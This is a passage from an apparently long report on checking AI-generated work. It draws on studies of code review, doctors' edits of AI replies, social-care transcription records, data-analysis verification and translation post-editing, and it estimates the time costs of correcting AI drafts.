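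The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared 1,660 projects that mainly used one of those languages with 1,095 that used others, from July 2020 to July 2022. After the release, pull requests rose by 4.3% in the first group relative to the second. Contributors in the first group also had to make 2.4% more follow-up changes for a given number of pull requests, which suggests that their first versions were slightly worse.

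To see who did the extra work, the researchers ranked 1,699 contributors by how much code they had submitted before the release. After the release, the least active quarter submitted 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter, called core contributors, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits (saved changes to the code). For a core contributor who had reviewed about 166 pull requests a year, that meant roughly ten more.

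This fits the account by Tate and Yang, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. The researchers couldn't see which individuals used Copilot. In their main model, the difference in reviewing between core contributors and the rest was significant only at the 10% level. They also estimated that each core contributor made 164 fewer commits a year. For ten extra reviews to explain that drop, each would have to take as long as sixteen commits, so something else probably also drew these people away from writing code. The data come from an early tool that suggested code as people typed, and current systems can produce far more code to review.

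One response is to have AI do some of the reviewing. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studies an AI reviewer that GitHub introduced in February 2025. The tool comments on pull requests, but a human maintainer still decides whether to accept them. Projects that adopted it received many more requests at first, and their maintainers had more to review. Later, people submitted fewer, but automated accounts, most of which followed fixed rules rather than using AI, kept submitting more. Reviews became faster for requests from people and slower for those from automated accounts. The paper concludes that the tool made reviewing more efficient but added to the maintainers' burden because it encouraged more submissions.

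A large company can also reserve senior staff for the riskiest work. Amazon may have tried this in 2026, though it denies part of the story. In March, the Financial Times reported on internal documents about a series of outages on Amazon's retail site. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) says the documents included an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote that more senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Treadwell also planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

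Amazon called the reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the outages involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Because Amazon's denial contradicts the reports, it is not a reliable example of a company that adopted a sign-off rule.

If Amazon's account of the outage is accurate, a senior engineer's approval might not have prevented it. A senior engineer can see that a change is badly written, but may not see that the reasoning behind it came from an old wiki page. Any such rule also works only if there are enough senior engineers to carry it out. Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025, most of them middle managers according to Roytburg, and another 16,000 in January.

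### When the recipient finds the errors

When nobody else checks, the recipient is left to find the errors, though few organisations would choose this arrangement. It takes no effort from the sender at first. Recipients sometimes know things that no reviewer on the sender's side could know. In the New Jersey case, the defence lawyers were well placed to notice that their clients had never said the words attributed to them.

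Lawyers, however, are unusually good at this kind of check. They have the case file, can look up every citation, and gain from finding a mistake in a ruling against their client. They also know to look for invented citations, since courts have sanctioned law firms for filing them. Even so, the flawed opinion in New Jersey had been on the docket for 22 days when the lawyers wrote to the court. A consultancy's client usually has neither the source documents nor any reason to suspect that nobody has read the briefing, and may act on a wrong figure long before discovering the error.

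Workslop is AI-generated work passed on within an organisation that looks finished but leaves the recipient to supply the substance. It saves the sender time but takes up the recipient's, and researchers have tried to measure this lost time by surveying workers. The recipient may also know less about the job than the sender, and so take longer to make the same correction.

The same thing happens when outsiders send work to experts. cURL, an open-source project, used to pay people who reported security flaws in its software. It ended the scheme in January 2026 because, according to Xu and colleagues, a surge of low-quality AI-generated reports was taking up its maintainers' attention and leading to few real fixes. The senders could produce a report in minutes and lost nothing if it was wrong, while the maintainers had to investigate each report to find out whether it was right.

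Leaving errors to the recipient is reasonable when both sides have agreed to it. An analyst can send a colleague a draft, say that it is unchecked, and ask whether the structure works. The colleague then knows not to rely on the figures.

### Whether juniors who check will learn to check

Juniors have traditionally learned to judge work by producing it and having someone more experienced correct it. If a chatbot writes the drafts, juniors have little chance to build this skill, yet a firm that assigns them the checking relies on it. Bainbridge had a similar fear about later generations of operators in automated plants.

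*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports this concern among leaders in the legal profession, where basic research, cite-checking and first drafts used to be "rites of passage" for junior lawyers. Cite-checking is a form of verification, so the profession has long treated some checking as good training. But those juniors also wrote drafts, and it is hard to say how much they would have learned from checking alone.

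In software, junior staff may not get to check AI output at all. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, interviewed six senior software engineers in South Korea and eight students or recent graduates who hoped to join the industry. They found that seniors working with AI were absorbing the entry-level work that newcomers used to learn from, such as minor bug fixes and routine debugging. When a senior both prompts the AI and checks the result, no part of the task is left for a junior. The eight students and graduates had not yet started work, so the study cannot show how employees' skills have changed. Yu and Moon also acknowledge that hiring for entry-level jobs exposed to AI began to weaken before ChatGPT appeared, so AI is at most part of the reason for the decline.

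Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning through reading, research, and trial and error. Several thought that the effort of finding an answer had helped them learn. A junior who starts with a finished draft misses that effort, and research on teaching gives some support to the idea that it helps. Yu and Moon cite work by Kapur, who found that learners who struggled with an unfamiliar problem before receiving instruction understood it better than those who received instruction first.

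Junior staff can also learn from reviewing. An analyst who reviews ten briefings in the time it takes to write one sees more subjects and more kinds of mistake, and a partner can explain what he missed. Some evidence supports this. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), senior engineers said that juniors can learn a new technology more easily with AI. After completing a task with AI, most of the junior engineers rated their mental investment at 4 out of 5, so they seem to have stayed engaged. But these were their own ratings, and a person can work hard at something without learning much from it. One senior engineer warned that people learn from creating messes, and a junior who only reviews has less opportunity to make them.

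A 2024 experiment described in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* suggests that what people learn depends a lot on how they use AI. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 interface did worse in a later exam without AI than students who had never used it. Most of this harm disappeared when the researchers modified GPT-4 to give step-by-step hints instead of answers. However, the students were solving problems rather than reviewing drafts, and none of these studies tested whether people who review AI output get better at finding its errors.

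If the results carry over, a junior should do some of the thinking before seeing the AI's version. The analyst could read the source documents and list what the briefing must contain before he opens the chatbot's draft. The list would also help him notice what the draft leaves out. The partner could check some of the same briefings independently and show him what he missed. He could also write one briefing in ten himself.

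All of this costs money. If a briefing takes the analyst four hours to write, one in ten costs $320 of his time for every ten briefings, plus the partner's time. The firm pays now, while the benefit comes years later and may go to another employer. Moving the best people from production to verification, as Fahn and Gong recommend, would improve the checks sooner but wouldn't train their successors. Tate and Yang write that when overloaded experts resign, firms may replace them with more junior staff, who are more inclined to trust AI output and sign it off quickly. A firm can avoid the cost of training by hiring experienced reviewers, but only while other firms keep training them.

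## Checking a draft, a summary and an analysis

AI drafts, summaries and analyses need different checks, and many office documents combine all three. A draft makes claims that a checker can trace to a source, a summary can leave things out, and an analysis can have errors in its data or arithmetic.

Suppose a council has hired the consultancy to advise on library opening hours. The analyst gives a chatbot the council's twelve-page evaluation of an evening-opening trial and asks for a paragraph for the client briefing. The chatbot writes:

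> During the evening-opening trial, visits to the four libraries taking part rose from 8,000 to 9,200 a month, an increase of 13%. Harwell and Osei (2022) found a similar effect in rural libraries. The council can therefore expect more visits if it extends evening opening to its other branches.

This invented paragraph has a wrong percentage, cites an article that doesn't exist and leaves out a fact that undermines its recommendation. No single check reliably finds all three.

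### Drafts: tracing every claim

To check a draft, the analyst first lists its factual claims. One sentence can contain several, and he may accept a wrong one because the rest of the sentence is right. He then looks for a passage in a source that supports each claim. If the draft cites a work, he opens it and reads enough to tell whether it supports the sentence.

| Claim | What the analyst finds |
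|---|---|
| Visits rose from 8,000 to 9,200 a month | The same figures on page 4 of the evaluation |
| This was an increase of 13% | No percentage in the evaluation, so he has to calculate it |
| Harwell and Osei found a similar effect in rural libraries | No trace of the article in any catalogue or index |
| Extending evening opening will bring more visits | A prediction, which depends on why visits rose |

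Tracing exposes the invented citation and shows that the percentage has no source. It does not find the omission, because the analyst's list contains only what the chatbot wrote.

He also has to trace each claim to evidence that doesn't come from the AI. West Midlands Police used material from Microsoft's Copilot while preparing a case for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match in November 2025. According to Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, Copilot had referred to disorder at an earlier match that never took place. Checking a list of past fixtures would have exposed the error. Thorne argues that a suitably qualified person should check important AI-generated material against the original evidence, and accepts that this uses up some of the time AI saves.

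Doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients also need to check the claims against the patient's record and their own medical knowledge. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors do this in a 2025 simulation. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers examined whether the doctors edited them out before "sending" the replies.

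Most of the doctors did not fix the errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) failed to deal with the errors adequately, and the doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits. If these ranges describe the four drafts separately, seven to nine doctors submitted each draft unedited, and at least four others edited it but left the error in. Those doctors may have softened the tone or added a greeting. A record that a doctor edited a reply is therefore weak evidence that the doctor checked its facts.

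Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload. The study was small and involved no real patients. It also can't show how often such errors occur in practice, because the researchers chose how many of the drafts would be wrong. It does measure how many of the errors doctors catch, and they caught about 30%, which is low for medical advice.

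AI-drafted replies can also leave out things a doctor would have included. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, which measured how closely AI-generated replies matched what the doctors would write. The AI drafts often ran too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and skipped follow-up questions. A doctor is more likely to notice a missing question if she decides what to ask before she opens the draft.

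### Summaries: reading the source first

The same order works for summaries. The checker reads the source, writes down the few points that any fair summary must include, and only then opens the AI's version. If she reads the summary first, she may search the source for the points it contains and overlook the rest. After comparing the summary with her list, she can trace its claims as she would for a draft.

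The analyst finds the omission on page 9, where the council's evaluators explain that building work had closed half of one library until the week the trial began. That library accounts for 900 of the 1,200 extra visits. At the other three, visits rose from 6,500 to 6,800, less than 5%. Evening opening may have had little to do with the rise, so the recommendation is much weaker than the paragraph suggests.

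Twelve pages take perhaps twenty minutes to read, so he has little reason to read only some of them. If he read three pages at random, he would have only a one in four chance of reading page 9.

Sampling makes more sense when the source is a large collection of similar items. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, Yun, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave 16 product managers 25 minutes to propose improvements to an app, using an AI tool the researchers had built. The managers had 12 interview transcripts and 132 customer reviews, too much to read closely in that time. The researchers listed overreliance on the AI among the problems they observed.

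A manager in this position could read 20 of the 132 reviews, chosen at random. If 13 of the reviews make the same complaint, she has an 89% chance of seeing it and can then check whether the AI's summary mentions it. If only one customer reports that the app deleted his files, she has a 15% chance of seeing that review. A random sample is therefore more likely to show that a summary has missed a common theme than a rare but serious one. She can improve her chances of finding rare problems by also searching all the reviews for words such as "lost" and "deleted". Someone checking a summary of a long report can similarly read the sections where authors usually put decisions, exceptions and reservations.

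### How social workers check AI records

Social workers who use AI transcription tools start with an advantage in checking the AI's summaries, because they took part in the conversations. The tools record a meeting and generate an official document from it. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that British councils have adopted them quickly, and that one tool was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studied the use of these tools across 17 authorities.

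The institute carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools. One of its researchers, Oliver Bruff, described the findings in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar on children's care. The local authorities made social workers responsible for checking and correcting the documents, and the social workers accepted this as part of their professional duty. But there was very little agreement about what a check should involve. Some checked the document line by line, which took so long that the tool saved them no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the council's system. Parker writes that some spent hours on their reviews.

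The interviewees had found several kinds of error in AI-generated records. One record described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. Others contained misspelt names or the names of the wrong people. Some described the weather or a family's pets at length when the social worker needed a record of how the parents' arguments were distressing a child. One social worker called the tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

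A two-minute skim might catch a wrong name or a strange remark about the weather. It is less likely to catch a fabricated symptom that fits the rest of the record, or the omission of something the child said. A social worker could check the record better if she wrote down the three or four most important points as soon as she left the meeting, before seeing the AI's version. If she checks the record a week later from memory, she may no longer be sure what the child said.

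Errors that got through are harder to identify. None of the social workers reported errors remaining in their own records, because they felt confident they had caught them, but some had seen possible AI errors in colleagues' work. Some employees at Argonne likewise worried about other people's overreliance but not their own. Everyone in a sample can be right about their own work only if the careless colleagues are all outside it. The interviews also don't show how common the errors are. Bruff said that councils' evaluations tend to measure time saved rather than the quality of the records.

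Accounts of the study sometimes fail to distinguish errors that someone caught from errors that everyone missed. The campaign group CARE (2026) writes that people have reported erroneous warnings of suicidal ideation in official records. But in the case Bruff described, the social worker removed the passage before the record reached the council's system. The case is evidence that the tools can make serious errors and that a check can catch them, but it doesn't show how often checks fail.

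Some faults are hard to find in a single record. Parker gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries. Suppose a tool tends to describe mothers as anxious and fathers as concerned. Either word may be fair in a given case, so a social worker who checks one record has nothing to correct. Seeing the pattern would require comparing many summaries of similar conversations, which is a job for the council or the supplier.

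Dumfries and Galloway council requires staff to edit every note and take responsibility for it before copying it into the social work system. Its head of social work, Stephen Morgan, told the same webinar that managers also check that records are personal to the child or family and don't look as though AI produced them. These rules probably improve the language, which matters when adults later ask to read their childhood files. But the doctors who edited replies without removing the errors show that an editing rule does not guarantee a factual check. A manager who wasn't at the meeting can't tell what a record leaves out without opening the transcript, and if staff remove the signs of AI writing, she loses a clue about which records to examine.

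Members of the public seem to care whether anyone checks. Jed Meers of the University of York told the webinar that his team had randomly assigned carers in England to read one of three versions of a social care assessment. In one, a social worker took notes by hand. In the other two, an AI tool produced the summary, but only one mentioned that a social worker had checked it. Carers who read the AI version that didn't mention a check judged the process much more harshly on almost every measure. But the scenario only had to mention a check by a social worker, which could mean either the two-minute skim or the line-by-line review.

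Parker wrote in February 2026 that it was unclear how much oversight these outputs need. Later that year the government published its first guidance on AI in social care in England. The guidance is non-statutory and includes principles on accountability and professional oversight, according to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026).

Parker says that, if used responsibly, the tools may produce records as good as or better than an overstretched social worker's notes. A fair test would compare checked AI records with the ones social workers wrote before, which also had mistakes and gaps, rather than with perfect ones.

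### Analyses: testing inputs, method and result

An analysis can be wrong in its inputs, its method or its result, and it helps to test these one at a time. For the inputs, the checker asks whether the data are complete and the figures comparable. For the method, she asks whether what the AI did with the data answers the question she had in mind. For the result, she asks whether the answer is plausible and recomputes at least one figure by hand.

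The wrong percentage in the library paragraph takes a few seconds to find. Visits rose by 1,200 from a starting figure of 8,000, which is 15%. The chatbot probably divided by the later figure, 9,200, which gives 13%, and it may have made the same mistake with other percentages in the briefing. Testing the inputs is also another way the analyst could find out about the building work, since he would ask whether all four libraries were fully open in both periods.

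In an example from *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023), someone asks an AI assistant how many items bought in November customers later returned. The person wants the number of different products, which is two, but the assistant adds up the units returned and answers five. The data and the addition are correct, but the assistant has counted the wrong thing. A checker who repeated the sum would get five again and feel reassured. To catch the error, she has to start from the original question and work out the answer her own way.

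The researchers watched 22 professionals from a large software company check work of this kind. They told participants that an intern had used an AI assistant and wasn't sure whether the answer was right. The answers were real outputs from Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that writes and runs analysis code, and most of them contained errors. Participants could see the AI's explanation of its steps, its code, and tables showing the original data, intermediate stages and result. They worked at their own pace, thinking aloud.

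They carried out 52 checks. In 41, they began by examining the procedure to see what the AI had done. Often they looked at the data to see whether the numbers made sense only after something had bothered them. Someone noticed a possible problem but had not yet confirmed an error 31 times, and 17 of these led to a closer look at the data. The data became the main focus at some point in 25 of the 52 checks.

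Starting with the procedure is reasonable, since it shows where an error could have entered. Two participants found from the AI's written explanation that it had carried out its steps in the wrong order. But some errors leave little sign in the procedure, so people who examine the data only after noticing a problem may miss them. In one task, the AI had to list the five top-rated Nivea products, and it missed those sold under the brand name "Nivea Men". A filter for "Nivea" looks correct in the code. One participant discovered the error by looking through the data tables and seeing the second brand name.

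Many of the useful checks were quick. One participant went back to the procedure because 2,800 flights a day into one city "felt like a lot". Another noticed *Jurassic World* in a list that was supposed to contain only Bollywood films. Gu and colleagues recommend that analysts write down what they expect before they look at the result, so they can investigate where the two differ.

Not knowing the programming language did not always prevent participants from checking the analysis. One participant with no experience of Python worked out how they would have answered the question in SQL, a database language, and compared those steps with the AI's explanation and the comments in its code. Others lost confidence because they couldn't follow the code. A manager who checks AI analysis but can't program may therefore benefit more from learning what it means to filter, group and merge data than from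 learning to write Python.

Conditions in the study favoured careful checking. Participants had no deadline, had just completed a practice task containing an error, and only had to decide whether the answer was right. Even so, they noticed no issue during 18 of the 52 checks, although only 13 of the outputs were correct, so a few wrong analyses seem to have passed without a query. The study dates from 2023 and current systems make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a vague question can have two reasonable readings however capable the system is.

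Researchers face the same choice of checks in their own work. Kelley and colleagues used AI-assisted code to statistically analyze the survey described earlier, and wrote that one of them had validated it. One could validate such code by reading it line by line or by recomputing some of the results from the raw answers. Reading the code is better for finding mistakes in the logic, while recomputing results can reveal that the code handled the data in a way nobody expected.

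### Asking an AI to do the checking

Asking the chatbot whether its own answer is right is quicker than these procedures but does not replace them. If the analyst asked it to justify the reference to Harwell and Osei, it might withdraw the reference or supply an abstract and page numbers that are also invented. Neither reply would settle whether the article exists. The chatbot might also withdraw the visit figures if he challenged them, even though they are correct.

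An AI's explanation of how it reached its answer may also be unreliable because, as Thorne points out, the AI may generate it afresh instead of recording the process that produced the answer. A plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In the study by Gu and colleagues, one participant at first doubted a wrong result but became confident in it after comparing the AI's explanation and code with the data. Another worked out from the explanation and code what the result should look like, and accepted a wrong answer because it matched. This participant did form an expectation before checking, as the researchers recommend, but based it on the AI's own output.

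It is more useful to ask the chatbot for something a person can verify. The analyst can trace claims faster by asking for the page and exact wording behind each one and then looking them up. He can also ask which facts in the evaluation count against the recommendation. If the chatbot mentions the building work on page 9, he can confirm it in a minute, but he learns little if it mentions nothing, because it may have missed the same fact twice.

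The other shortcut is to ask a second model, as some of the small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria did. If the analyst gives it only the paragraph, it could spot the wrong percentage, because both visit figures are there, and it might look for the article and fail to find it. But it would have no way of knowing about the building work. If the analyst also gives it the evaluation, it could find all three errors. It could also raise false alarms, and the analyst would have to check each one.

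Suppose the firm runs 1,000 briefings past a second model, and 50 of them contain a consequential error. The model flags 30 of the 50, along with 95 of the 950 sound briefings. Only about a quarter of the 125 flagged briefings contain an error, but that is enough to make them well worth checking. Of the 875 briefings the model passes, 20 still contain an error, or 2.3%. The half-hour check on a client briefing broke even at 3.3%, so the analyst could reasonably skip the passed briefings when an error would cost $2,000.

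The result changes if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. If the second model flags only 10 of the 50, the briefings it passes have an error rate of 4.5%, and the analyst should still check them. The analyst can't tell from the second model's answers whether the two models share mistakes. To find out, the firm would need someone to check a random sample of the passed briefings properly against their sources.

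## Correcting the output, prompting again or starting over

Once the analyst has found faults in a draft, he can correct it himself, prompt the chatbot for another version, or put the draft aside and write the document from the sources.

### When each choice is cheapest

Suppose the document is a one-page progress note that the analyst could write and check himself in 60 minutes. The chatbot drafts it in seconds. He takes 30 minutes to check the draft, finds ten faults, and needs 4 minutes to fix each one. The note takes him 70 minutes in total, ten more than it would have without the chatbot.

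| Faults in the draft | Checking and fixing, in total | Fixing alone, after the check | Writing afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 10 | 70 minutes | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 20 | 110 minutes | 80 minutes | 60 minutes |

If he finds ten faults, fixing the draft is still quicker than starting over. He has already spent the half hour checking it, and fixing the faults takes 40 minutes while writing afresh takes 60. Starting over is quicker only if he has found more than fifteen faults. With eight to fifteen, using the draft was a mistake, but abandoning it after a full check would not save time.

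Starting over saves him time only if he gives up on the draft early. Ten minutes into the check, he still has 20 minutes of checking and 40 of fixing ahead, which is as long as starting over would take. By then he has probably seen three or four faults and must guess how many are left. It therefore makes sense to check one or two paragraphs closely first, and to start over if they are bad.

The table understates the case for starting over, for two reasons. He has already read the sources to check the draft, so he may now be able to write the note in 35 minutes. Starting over also removes the errors he missed. If he catches 60% of errors, finding ten suggests that six or seven remain, though his own version would have some mistakes too.

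Prompting again takes perhaps two minutes, but he then has to check the new text. Even if it has only three faults, he needs 44 minutes to prompt, check and fix it, compared with 40 minutes to fix the ten faults he already knows about. A new prompt is worthwhile when many faults have one cause, such as using last year's report instead of this year's, and he notices this before he has checked the rest. It is also worthwhile for a single paragraph, if he uses software to compare the two versions and make sure the chatbot changed nothing else.

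### Why people keep editing

Some people give up on a bad draft, as workers at the small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria did, but it is easy to keep correcting for too long because nobody knows the total time it will take until the end. The analyst finds the faults one at a time, and a 4-minute fix always looks better than an hour of writing. If he decides again at each fault, he can fix twenty without starting over ever seeming sensible.

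The effort he has already spent also affects his choice. Counting the half hour of checking as a reason to keep the draft is what economists call the sunk-cost fallacy, because he can't get that time back either way. If the draft has twenty faults, he might spend 80 minutes repairing it so that the 30 minutes of checking don't seem wasted.

The draft can also anchor him, keeping his judgement close to the version he saw first. Without it, he might have opened the library briefing with the building work that explains most of the extra visits. The chatbot opened with the rise in visits, so he adds the building work as a qualification in the third paragraph. Each sentence is now accurate, but the briefing still follows the chatbot's argument. Changing the structure would mean rewriting most of the page, and working through a list of faults does not prompt him to consider it.

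If he already lists the main points before opening a draft, putting them in order would give him a structure to compare with the chatbot's. A time limit would help with the other two problems. He could decide beforehand to write the note himself if the draft isn't nearly right after 20 minutes.

### Post-editing in translation

Translators have the longest record of this kind of work. Post-editing means correcting machine translation to a required standard, and agencies were paying for it well before chatbots existed. *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) describes it as a common practice among translation providers, who want to raise productivity and lower costs. The paper uses a division of effort into three kinds that comes from the translation scholar Hans Krings:

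- **Temporal effort** is the time a translator takes to turn the machine's output into an adequate text, usually measured per word.
- **Technical effort** is the physical editing. Researchers count keystrokes, or the words a translator inserts, deletes, replaces and moves.
- **Cognitive effort** is the thinking needed to spot a problem and decide what to do about it. Researchers can't observe it directly, so some of them record how often and how long translators pause.

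These can differ widely for the same correction. If the machine has dropped the word "not" from a contract clause, the translator types only four characters, including the space, but may first have to read the clause three times. A count of edits would rank this among the easiest corrections in the document. Timing the work includes the time spent thinking, but *Estimating post-editing effort* points out that timings cost more to collect and that translators must not take breaks mid-sentence.

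Studies have generally found that post-editing saves time. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), it reduced translation time by 63% and keystrokes by 59%, and the finished translations were of similar quality. Translators paused 63% less often, but their average pause was 12% longer. They seem to have had less to think about overall but harder decisions when they did stop. *Time Is Effort* (2025) cites earlier studies in which post-editing raised productivity and could produce better translations than working from scratch.

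Edited text can also keep traces of the machine's version. *Post-editese* (2019) compared post-edited texts with ordinary human translations in three datasets covering five translation directions. The post-edited texts used simpler and more conventional language and carried over more features of the source language. Translators may have anchored on the machine's phrasing, or they may have left acceptable sentences alone because their task was to correct errors, not to improve the style. A text can therefore pass a check for errors and still differ from what the translator would have written. The comparison predates current large language models, which may leave different traces.

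The time savings may not carry over to office work. A translator can notice an omission by comparing each translated sentence with the source sentence next to it. An assistant checking a two-page briefing against a sixty-page report cannot compare them line by line. Translators also know what a finished translation must contain, while an analyst may still be working out what the client needs.

### What post-editing pays

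Agencies usually pay less per word for post-editing than for translation. *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland between June 2024 and January 2025. Agencies paid the Belgian freelancers an average of €0.10 per word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, about 40% less.

Whether this is a pay cut depends on how much time the machine saves. Suppose a translator produces 500 words an hour and earns €50 an hour at the translation rate. At €0.06 a word, she has to edit 833 words an hour to earn the same, which means spending 40% less time on each word. If the machine translation saves her 63% of the time, as in the English–Hindi study, she earns €81 an hour. If it is poor and saves her only 20%, she earns €37.50. She has usually agreed the rate before she finds out how good the draft is, so she bears the risk of a bad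 one.

Paying by the hour would move that risk to the agency. In the survey by Girletti and Lefer, 59 of 81 Belgian respondents and 76 of 94 Swiss ones thought hourly rates suited post-editing best, and respondents said these rates account for the quality of the raw translation. But Belgian agencies paid by the word in 63 of the 79 cases that freelancers described. Swiss freelancers mostly charged their direct clients by the hour, at roughly the same rate for post-editing as for revising a human translation. Hourly pay also has a drawback for translators, because slower ones earn more for the same work.

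Agencies have a reasonable case for post-editing. The studies support their claim that it is faster, and lower prices let customers translate material they might otherwise leave untranslated. Girletti and Lefer describe a focus group in which representatives of eight UK language companies considered hourly rates among the least useful pricing methods but recognised that word rates had pitfalls for freelancers. An agency can quote a customer a price per word before work begins, but it can't know in advance how many hours the editing will take.

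Some in the industry also want to change how they pay for post-editing. One contributor to a 2025 article from ELIA, an association of language companies, argued that post-editing fragmented AI translations requires payment based on expertise rather than word counts. Others think post-editing keeps people in the process. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* reports that failures of AI-only translation often pushed customers back towards human involvement. These sources are companies and trade publications describing their own market, but many translators would prefer post-editing to no work.

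### Deadlines and control

Large language models have added to the pressure that earlier machine translation put on translators. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of members of Quebec's professional association. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing, and many said clients had insisted on AI tools. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were considering it and 52.8% were not. Only 175 of about 2,750 members completed the survey, and those most affected by AI may have been the most likely to respond.

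Evidence on deadlines is mostly anecdotal. According to AI Directory, which summarises interviews by the Financial Times, several translators said agencies expect post-editing to go much faster than translation and pay less for that reason. One subtitle translator's pay fell from about $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. She would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same, but even a 63% time saving would make her only 2.7 times as fast. In a 2026 poll by CIOL, the UK's Chartered Institute of Linguists, a translator wrote that an agency had halved its post-editing rates a year earlier and was now asking for a further cut. These two cases may not be typical of agencies.

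Working conditions may matter more to post-editors than the task itself. The UK's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI, 2026) reported that post-editors had lower wellbeing and were more likely to consider leaving if their rates were unclear, they had little control over how the work was organised, and project managers left them out of decisions. Translators with steady work and fair, transparent arrangements were more satisfied. This is a correlation, and agencies may offer better terms to translators who were already doing well.

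A translator who post-edits can also lose her claim to the text. *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?* (Mao and Zheng, 2026) describes concern that generative AI may erode translators' ownership of their texts, though translators respond in different ways. Slator's *Should Linguists Be Credited for Book Post-Editing* reports that in April 2025 Denmark's translators' association and the authors' society said publishers should not label post-edited books as translations. Publishers had been crediting post-editors as translators, which entitled the post-editors to payments when libraries lent the books. The position protects people who translate from scratch, but it doesn't settle what credit a post-editor deserves for months of work on a book.

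### Repairing AI text, images and code

Freelancers in other trades now sell similar repairs. According to La Nación's *Nueva paradoja de la IA*, citing the Guardian, jobs on Freelancer.com tagged with phrases such as "AI error" rose by 87% to 10,760 between August 2025 and June 2026. The jobs included graphic design, video editing and copywriting. The platform's chief executive, Matt Barrie, said the customers are often small businesses that make a first version with AI, notice errors and can't fix them.

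More people using AI would also produce more repair jobs, so the growth doesn't show that AI output is getting worse or that freelancers are better off. La Nación also cites a study in which listings for freelance work exposed to automation fell by 21% in the eight months after ChatGPT's release. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, adds that freelancers complain of low offers for the repairs.

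The work needed to repair AI output varies widely, according to freelancers whose interviews with NBC News Al-Sibai relays in *Desperate Companies Now Hiring Humans to Fix What AI Botched*. Lisa Carstens, an illustrator in Spain, said some AI-generated logos need little work. Others need a complete redraw that stays true to the AI version, which often takes her longer than designing a logo herself. Because the client wants to keep the AI design, Carstens can't start over, even when she knows that would be quicker. Harsh Kumar, a developer in India, had repaired software that clients built with AI, including a chatbot that gave wrong answers and leaked details of the system.

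Copywriters describe the same mismatch between pay and work. Kiesha Richardson, a freelance writer in the US state of Georgia, told NBC that half her jobs were rewrites of AI text. She often had to do her own research because the text explained too little. Companies paid less for rewriting because they assumed it was easier, but she said it often took as much mental work as writing the piece herself. A copywriter at a Miami cybersecurity firm told the Guardian that after his employer adopted AI, quality fell and each piece took much longer, according to Futurism's *AI Is Turning Workplaces Into Hopeless Gridlock*. He also described a decline in morale, which may be partly because the firm had laid off several of his colleagues.

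These anecdotes come from people whom reporters found because they had a story to tell, and writers who need to make only light edits are less likely to appear in such articles. In *AI Rivalry as a Craft*, Varanasi, Wiesenfeld and Nov (2025) interviewed 25 experienced writing professionals and found a more mixed picture. Those who embraced AI handed tedious tasks to it but also took on the work of managing it, which the researchers call invisible labor.

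A freelancer can reduce her risk by charging to assess AI output before she quotes a price for fixing it. If Carstens charged for half an hour to examine a logo and then quoted one price for fixing it and another for a new design, the client would learn whether the AI version was worth keeping before paying to have it fixed.

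## Counting the hours

Freelancers who charge by the hour for repairing AI output have a record of how long it takes them. Salaried staff usually have none, so an employer who wants to know whether AI saves time on a piece of work has to estimate everything that goes into it, including the time of people who never touched the chatbot:

net gain = time without AI − time spent prompting, checking and correcting − time imposed on others

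### Working out the net gain

Suppose the consultancy's analyst takes 120 minutes to write a market report without the chatbot. With it, he spends 15 minutes prompting, 45 checking and 20 correcting, a total of 80, so he saves 40 minutes. But for three reports in ten, a recipient still spends an hour dealing with a problem, such as a missing table or a figure that makes no sense. That averages 18 minutes per report, which reduces the firm's saving to 22 minutes.

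The analyst may never hear about the hour the recipient spent. If someone asks him how much time AI saves, he will say 40 minutes, and he will be right about his own time. If he skipped the checking and sent the chatbot's draft straight to five colleagues, he would spend 15 minutes on it and save 105. But if each colleague then spent 25 minutes working out which figures to trust, that would take 125 minutes in total, and the firm would lose 20 minutes overall.

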